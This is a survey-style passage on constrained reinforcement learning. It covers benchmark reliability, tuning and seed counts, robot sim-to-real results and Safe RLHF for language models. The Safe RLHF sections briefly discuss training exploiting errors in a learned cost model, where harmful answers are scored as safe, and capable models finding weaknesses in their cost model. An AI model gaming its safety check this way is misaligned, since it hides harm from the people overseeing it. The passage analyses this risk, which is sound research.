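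Some of the 24 combinations hardly test safety. Ordinary PPO won two of them because the way of walking it learned happened to stay within the limit. On the middle level of Point Goal, PPO earned 30.0, while P3O earned 64.1 and FOCOPS 73.3 with costs below 25. No constrained agent can beat the best unconstrained policy, so PPO must have fallen far short of it. Differences in return between methods therefore reflect both how much return the safety limit takes away and how well each method happened to learn.

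Learning from images remained hard. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and three constrained methods on camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. No method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it did with sensor readings, and the constrained methods no longer met the limit reliably.

### What tuning can do to a ranking

FOCOPS performed best at all three levels of Point Push, the task of pushing a block to a target. At the easiest level its reward was 64.3, against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 17.2 for the PID version, a gap that looks decisive with ten seeds.

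Tomilin and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. PPO's clip limits how much one update can change an action's probability. The main comparison used a clip of 0.3, a default that other researchers had chosen for unconstrained walking. The table shows the reward on Point Push at the easiest level after 300 million steps, with three seeds.

| Clip | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | P3O |
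|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 |

Costs stayed between 24.6 and 25.9 throughout. All three methods overtook FOCOPS, which does not use the clip and earned a reward of 50.3 in the same test. A weaker penalty on policy change also raised FOCOPS's reward, to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps, but that is still below 81. The original PPO paper had found a clip value of 0.2 best in 2017, so a more ordinary choice would already have reversed the ranking.

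The clip is a shared learning setting and has nothing to do with safety. In general, the shared learning settings changed the reward much more than the settings of the safety mechanisms did. For methods other than Sauté, the safety settings changed the reward by a factor of about 2.5 at most. For most methods, the cost was far less sensitive than the reward and stayed close to the limit in most configurations. A comparison with default settings may therefore be reliable evidence of which methods meet the limit, but very weak evidence of which earns the most reward.

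Sauté's poor result has a similar cause. Sootla and colleagues did not discount costs in their own experiments when they updated the agent's remaining budget. CRAX used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes an unspent budget grow by 1% at every step, so the budget soon barely limits the agent. Raising the factor to 0.999 reduced the cost on Point Goal from 93.6 to 0.2, but it also reduced the reward from 34.6 to −0.6. Neither setting matches the published method, so a safe rate of 25% is weak evidence against Sauté.

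Results for the same baseline vary between research groups too. Eckel and colleagues report a final cost of 265 for SAC-Lag on a task where a one-legged robot must hop below a speed limit. Another group measured 17 for the same algorithm, task and limit in 2026, with a tenth of the training steps. A new method could therefore look like a large improvement or an unremarkable one, depending on which of these results it is compared with.

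### Agents that reuse data or learn a model

PPO, TRPO and most of the constrained methods built on them are on-policy, meaning they discard their data after each update. Ray and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that such an agent has to keep experiencing unsafe events to continue learning about them. They recommended two alternatives: off-policy agents, which store and reuse their experience, and model-based agents, which learn to predict their environment and can train on those predictions.

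Off-policy methods have since become competitive. In CRAX, the Lagrangian version of SAC met the cost limit on all four tasks Tomilin and colleagues tested it on. It earned a reward of 4,988 on the low-ceiling task, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. It earned less than PPO-Lagrangian on two other tasks, where it used only a small part of its cost budget. With equal numbers of steps, neither off-policy nor on-policy methods did better on every task.

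Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, try to stop Lagrangian methods from oscillating around the limit. Their method adds a second source of pressure towards safety:

1. For each stored state, the algorithm takes the action that the current policy would choose and generates a few dozen small random changes to it.
2. A network that predicts future cost evaluates the candidates. The algorithm picks the one with the best combination of low predicted violation and small change.
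3. If that candidate is better than the original action, the update pulls the policy towards it, with a multiplier of its own.
4. This multiplier rises while such corrections are needed and does not fall afterwards, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy strays again.

The robot always executes its own action, so the method does not filter out unsafe actions during training. Liu and colleagues tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and one or three million steps. The table compares the SAC version with SAC-Lag and with CVPO, an older off-policy method without the usual multiplier updates. Each cell gives the average return and cost over 500 test episodes.

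| Task | SAC-Lag | CVPO | SGPC with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,659 / 10.7 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,974 / 0.5 | 3,006 / 2.1 | 6,005 / 0.0 |
| Point Goal | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| Car Goal | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.3 / 23.5 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| Point Button | 32.6 / 26.9 | 32.4 / 25.1 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SGPC's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks. Its reward was much higher than CVPO's on most of the speed-limit tasks, but a little lower on the three navigation tasks, where CVPO's average cost was either just under the limit or 0.1 over it. On those three tasks, SGPC stayed further below the limit but did not solve the constrained problem better.

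A policy whose average cost is within the limit can still exceed it in some episodes. On Point Goal, SGPC's cost had a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had stayed within the limit of 25, the standard deviation could not have been higher than 12.5, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues also ran CPO for the same number of steps. It earned 7.1 on Point Goal, but its learning curves were still rising on several tasks, and they note that on-policy methods may need more data. The result shows how much faster an agent can learn when it reuses its experience, but it is not a fair measure of CPO's final performance.

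The best-known model-based agent is SafeDreamer, from 2023, which adds a Lagrangian method to Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The SafeDreamer paper reports nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both from sensor readings and from images alone. ActSafe and SOOPER, which also learn a model, kept violations low in their own tests with images. These results are encouraging because the CRAX baselines failed in this same setting. But CRAX includes no model-based methods, and Liu and colleagues compared SGPC only with model-free ones. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain on CRAX's tasks if every method received the same tuning effort.

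### What three seeds can support

Many results in this field rest on three to five seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained every CRAX baseline with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer. On average, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Using more than five seeds narrowed it only slightly. On the hardest tasks, intervals of about 30% remained even with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally fails to learn at all.

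Small samples can also understate the variation between runs. On two of the tasks, including Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 revealed more variation.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, asked whether confidence intervals can be trusted. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, so that they knew the true averages almost exactly. Then they drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as a published experiment. They computed intervals with the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the data, and counted how often the intervals missed the true average.

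A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value at most 5% of the time. When every task counted equally, bootstrap intervals met that standard only with more than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless it was clearly ahead on every task. None of the tasks had constraints, and the exact numbers may not carry over to Safety Gym. But there is no obvious reason why larger robots and a second noisy quantity, the cost, would reduce the number of seeds needed.

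Jordan and colleagues recommend that researchers soften their claims about rankings and run more experiments that test why an algorithm works. Of the 144 experimental papers they surveyed from a leading 2022 conference, 91% included a performance comparison and 35% included an explanatory experiment.

Some three-seed results are still informative. Safety Gym's averages combine 18 tasks, so each uses 54 training runs, and Jordan and colleagues found that adding tasks reduces the uncertainty of an overall score. The difference between violations of 0.593 and 0.018 is too large to be explained by unlucky seeds. But a 10% advantage in return on one task with three seeds, the size of many claimed improvements, is well within the random variation between seeds.

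More runs do not correct for a poor setting or a bug, though, because every run shares it. With ten seeds, FOCOPS looked clearly superior on Point Push, and with a hundred its lead would have looked even clearer. The lead disappeared only when Tomilin and colleagues changed the clip.

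## Evidence from physical robots and language models

A simulator records every unsafe event and can reset the robot after a crash without repairs. Neither is true of a real machine, so engineers usually train a policy in simulation and copy the finished network to the robot. Whether the policy still meets its limits depends on how closely the simulator resembles the machine. Language models produce the same kind of text in training as they do for users, but nobody can write a formula for how harmful that text is, so researchers have to learn the cost function from human judgements.

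### Walking robots with limits on their joints

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, compared five constrained algorithms on a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot: P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO, FOCOPS and interior-point policy optimization (IPO). IPO adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. An "N" before an algorithm's name marks a version that rescales the cost advantages to a standard size. On flat ground, no joint was supposed to turn faster than 6 radians per second. The cost limit was zero for all the constrained methods except N-IPO and CRPO, which need a small positive limit to work. The researchers tuned this limit, setting it to 0.1 for N-IPO and 0.01 for CRPO in the runs below.

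| Method | Reward | Violations per episode | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 | – |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

Most of the methods almost eliminated violations and lost little reward. The differences between the leading methods are smaller than the variation within each, and the figures come from each method's best runs, so the evidence for ranking N-P3O first is weak. N-P3O's practical advantage is that it worked at the first setting.

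A limit of zero changes how some of these methods behave. Costs are never negative, so they cannot fall below the limit, and the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. PPO-Lagrangian's result depended on the multiplier's starting value. The robot earned a reward of 1.7 with a starting value of about 0.69, and 23.7 with a starting value of about 0.24. P3O's penalty normally switches on at the limit, so with a limit of zero it is almost always on. N-P3O therefore acts much like a fixed penalty, except that the rescaling strengthens it as violations become rare.

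The definition of the cost also affected how often and by how much the robot broke the speed limit. When the cost was 1 for any step with a violation, N-P3O's policy broke the limit 0.53 times per episode, by 1.02 on average. When the cost was the squared excess over the limit, it broke the limit 2.77 times per episode, by 0.64 on average. To choose between these definitions, an engineer has to know whether frequent small violations or rare large ones wear out the motors sooner.

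For the hardware test, Lee and colleagues used a robot with wheels on its legs and trained it entirely in simulation, on rough ground. They set limits of 6 radians per second and 75 newton-metres of torque for the leg joints. The real actuators can manage about 8 and 100, so the robot could exceed the limits without damage. The baseline was PPO with hand-set penalties for exceeding the same limits.

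Both policies then controlled the real robot as it crossed a block 20 cm high. The N-P3O policy slowed down before stepping off, while the PPO policy sped up. N-P3O exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks and stayed within the torque limit, while PPO violated the limits far more. N-P3O also had fewer speed violations when the robot walked sideways as fast as it could, and it followed the commanded speed about as well as PPO. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both policies broke the speed and torque limits at some point in the experiments, so N-P3O remained cautious on the real robot without keeping to its limit of zero. They show individual runs rather than violation rates over many trials.

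The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models. Engineers also like constraints on walking robots because they leave fewer reward terms to tune. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, when they trained controllers for several legged robots with different bodies.

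Enforcing constraints more strictly can prevent a robot from learning. In the simulated experiments of *CaT* (2024), a robot trained with a method that ends the episode at the first violation never learned to walk, possibly because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives a useful signal.

### Limits met in simulation and broken on the machine

Researchers usually prepare policies for real robots with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's friction, masses and delays during training. In a CMDP, the cost limit then applies to the average over all these simulated worlds. Suppose two floor surfaces are equally likely, and a policy has an average cost of 5 on one and 35 on the other. Its overall average of 20 meets a limit of 25, but if the real floor resembles the second surface, the robot's average cost will exceed the limit.

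*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot.

Their own method, SPiDR, charges the agent for entering situations in which the simulator is unreliable. At each step, it simulates the same action under several sets of physical parameters and measures the variance $v(s,a)$ of the predicted next states. The agent then trains on the cost

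$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight on uncertainty, not a Lagrange multiplier. Any constrained algorithm can do the training. SPiDR met the limit on both machines, with five training seeds and five trials per policy on the car or ten on the quadruped. Its policies completed every trial on the quadruped without a fall, whereas an older robust method, run with default settings, succeeded in 12% of trials.

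An accompanying theorem guarantees safety on the real robot if $\lambda$ is large enough. The required value depends on the gap between simulator and reality, which nobody can measure without data from the real system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which tests a rival method in simulation, points out that SPiDR's penalty is tuned for each target environment. If tuning requires trials in the target environment, it may cause some of the unsafe experience that SPiDR is meant to avoid.

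Other hardware results are more reassuring. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* reports 500 real trials of a wheeled robot whose policy was trained under a CVaR constraint. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0%, but the safety rate hardly changed (99.1% and 99.2%). The laboratory matched the simulated layout, so the trials tested the policy against sensor noise and delays but not unfamiliar surroundings.

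*MANIGUARD* (2026) compared simulated and physical safety for a robot arm. Its three policies had learned by imitation instead of constrained training, but the comparison is relevant to any limit checked in a simulator. Each policy made 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on the arm under each of four conditions. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, and the rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88, but the simulated rates did not predict how unsafe a policy would be on the real arm. A simulator that ranks policies correctly is good enough for choosing between two of them, but not for showing that a policy meets a limit of 25, because that depends on the level of the cost.

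### A humanoid, a drone and a well-chosen penalty

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to avoid obstacles. All the training took place in simulation. Like CPO, their method restricts each update. With $g$ for the reward gradient, $b$ for the cost gradient and $e$ for the current excess over the limit, it chooses the direction $\Delta$ closest to $g$ that satisfies

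$$\alpha e + b^\top\Delta + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

The algorithm multiplies $\Delta$ by a step size before it changes the policy. If the cost is 10 below the limit and $\alpha = 0.1$, the predicted cost may rise by at most 1 per unit of step size, so the policy can use up only part of its remaining slack in one update. If the cost is 10 above the limit, the predicted cost has to fall by at least 1 per unit of step size.

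Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost stays near the limit throughout training. Unlike earlier results for this method, their theorem allows the biased estimates that PPO produces. But the number of episodes it requires per update grows with the number of network parameters. For 100,000 parameters, gradient components of at most 1, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, each update requires about 350 million episodes. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments did not meet this requirement.

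The researchers wanted to limit the probability of any unsafe event in an episode to $\delta$. Learning tended to stall when the cost showed only whether the whole episode was safe, so they limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is a stricter constraint. They also discounted later steps because this worked better, but it weakens the guarantee. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, a discount factor of 0.99 would raise the guaranteed bound from $\delta$ to about $30\delta$, which exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing when $\delta$ is above 3.4%.

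The experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. Across five seeds, the method violated its limits much less than ordinary PPO on the humanoid tasks. On squatting, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it performed the task better than CPO and about as well as PPO-Lagrangian. The trained policies ran on the physical humanoid and drone without further training, and the drone avoided oncoming obstacles. These hardware runs show that the policies transfer, but the violation rates come from simulation, so how often the policies fail on the physical robots was not measured.

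The squatting comparison also included PPO with a fixed penalty at several weights. With a well-chosen weight, PPO was about as safe as the constrained method and performed about as well. Mestres and colleagues object that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that they know no way to pick it in advance. On the drone, increasing the penalties made PPO's training unstable. Their evidence supports using constraints to avoid searching for the weight, but it doesn't show that a constrained method finds a better policy than PPO with a well-chosen weight.

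### Learning on the machine itself

In all of these studies, the robots made their dangerous mistakes in simulation. Safe exploration matters most when a robot learns on the physical hardware, but there is much less evidence for this case. One example is the race car in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which started from a cautious policy trained in a simulator.

Vignola and colleagues ran a similar test with SBSRL, which checks each policy against several learned models. Their car also had to reach a goal behind tyres, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. SBSRL started from a policy and a model trained on recorded drives of the real car. Over three seeds, it improved on the starting policy and kept the cost within the limit throughout. A version that used only the average cost prediction and ignored disagreement between the models had higher costs during training.

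Both experiments come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich and use the same kind of car and task, so they are closer to a replication than to evidence from two different applications. Both algorithms also assume separate episodes, so someone has to return the car to its starting position after each run, which Vignola and colleagues describe as difficult in practice.

Other researchers make robots safe during learning without limiting expected cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) converts the agent's actions into motions that stay inside a known safe region, and a robot using it improved at air hockey over 3,000 real episodes. The method requires constraints written as formulas and a model of the robot's dynamics. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules, on the grounds that systems built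 on CMDPs or shields often need complicated hardware. If an engineer can write down where the arm must not go, a rule that blocks those positions is simpler than a limit on how often the arm enters them on average. A CMDP is more useful where the danger depends on a long sequence of actions or where some risk is unavoidable.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. RLHF then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

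A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict. The most helpful answer to a question about committing a crime may be the most harmful one. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and treated the problem as a CMDP:

1. Crowdworkers label each response as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. They also rank responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
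2. A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels.
3. PPO trains the language model on reward minus weighted cost, while a Lagrange multiplier rises or falls with the average cost.
4. Researchers look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, add them to the data, and start another round.

The labels make a cost of zero meaningful. The cost model estimates the probability that people would call a response harmful as $1/(1+e^{-C})$, where $C$ is the cost, so a cost of 0 means a 50% probability and a cost of 2 means 88%.

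Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness also improved, so the model did not become safe by refusing everything. When human evaluators compared responses, the model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

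Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost $C \le 0$ for every response to every prompt. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. An average limit is riskier for a language model trained this way than for a robot whose costs are never negative, because the cost model gives safe responses negative scores. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −2 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable safety margin $d$ that lowers the permitted average, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones.

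### Does a tuned fixed weight do as well?

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier on both qualities in GPT-4's evaluations. They tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so it is unknown how a finer search would do.

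In theory, a fixed weight should work better for language models than it did for the delivery robot. RLHF normally subtracts a penalty $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the new model does not drift too far from it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the fact that the best policy for a fixed weight then has an explicit formula. In the case of one reward and one cost, it is

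$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This policy is unique and can be random. Suppose the delivery robot's original policy picks each route half the time and $\beta = 1$. A fixed weight of about 12.8 then makes the robot take the short route on exactly 40% of trips, which no weight could guarantee without the divergence penalty. A weight of 13 gives 38%, so the weight need not be very precise. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, a weight of 13 gives less than 1%, so the policy is again sensitive to small changes in the weight.

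A designer who knew the optimal multiplier could therefore fix it from the start without loss, provided that training finds the best policy. Learning the multiplier mainly saves the designer from searching for that value, much as it did with the humanoid. The driving experiment of Girgis and colleagues tested only two sets of fixed weights, too few to show whether well-chosen fixed weights would do as well as a learned multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed weight but applies the penalty only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. P3O uses the same kinked penalty, and in both methods the weight has to be larger than the optimal multiplier, which is unknown.

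### What later work changed

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, so an operator could adjust the balance without retraining.

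Theorists have also extended the framework to conversations. Safe RLHF handles one prompt and one response, while *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a conversation with no fixed end as a discounted CMDP. Its two algorithms learn from human comparisons without a reward model and provably converge to the global optimum.

Zeroth-order methods estimate a gradient by changing the model slightly and asking people to judge the changed versions. Those versions might produce harmful text even if the main model does not, and the people at risk during training include the annotators who read it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore applies safe exploration to language models by requiring every version that runs during training to meet the harmlessness limits. It proves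 that its algorithm achieves this with high probability.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its constrained algorithm by fine-tuning Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters. The cost model in that experiment has seven billion, about a hundred times as many. Alpaca-7B also has about seven billion parameters, but it is still tiny compared with the leading models of 2026. Neither the Pythia-70m experiment nor the Alpaca-7B experiment shows how the method would behave on a model capable enough to find weaknesses in its cost model.

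### When the limit applies to an estimate

A robot's joint speed can be measured, and the main uncertainty is whether the simulator predicts it correctly. With language models, people judge how harmful a text is, and the cost model predicts their judgement with some error. Dai and colleagues measured this error on test data. The table's columns give results for the cost model from each of the three rounds and for a unified model trained on data from all three.

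| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless? | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Which of two responses is more harmful? | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

Accuracy in classifying text as harmful or harmless fell by 11 percentage points after the first round, when the researchers began adding prompts designed to defeat the model. A cost model's score on ordinary test data may therefore overstate its accuracy on the cases that matter most.

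An error rate of 14% can leave a lot of harm undetected. Suppose the unified model is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and someone uses it to discard every Alpaca response that it classifies as harmful. The measured rate of harm among the remaining responses is zero. The true rate is

$$\frac{0.531 \times 0.142}{0.531 \times 0.142 + 0.469 \times 0.858} \approx 16\%.$$

Errors in the cost model can cause more harm in training than in filtering, because training searches for responses with a high reward and a low estimated cost, which may include harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. A larger safety margin helps if the cost estimates are slightly too low everywhere, but not if the model consistently misses one kind of harm.

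Safe RLHF's final rate of 2.45%, measured with human labels instead of the cost model, is far below 16%, so learned costs can evidently guide training well despite their errors. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new cost model in every round, which presumably corrected some of the mistakes the previous round had exploited. But the human labels are also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time. Any kind of harm that most of them overlook would be missing from both the training data and the final measurement.

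This problem also affects the formal guarantees. When the cost comes from a learned model, a proof that the average cost meets its limit with 95% confidence applies only to that model's scores. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* takes its costs from the unified model that Dai's team released, so even perfect convergence there would only mean that the language model meets the cost limit according to that model, which has the error rates in the table.

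### Learning constraints from descriptions and safe examples

Learning a cost from labels requires examples of harm, which may be unavailable for a machine. A factory may have years of recordings in which nothing went wrong, and a network trained to predict cost from these alone would learn to always predict zero. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by combining violation-free data with a written description of the constraint. The goal is to learn a policy that never violates the constraint, without further trials on the machine.

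A description such as "keep away from the edge" is easier to write than a cost function, and non-specialists can read it. But an algorithm still has to decide which states the description applies to, and recordings without violations cannot show whether its interpretation is too lenient. Detecting this requires examples of unsafe behaviour, either from a simulator or from people who judge proposed situations before the machine encounters them.
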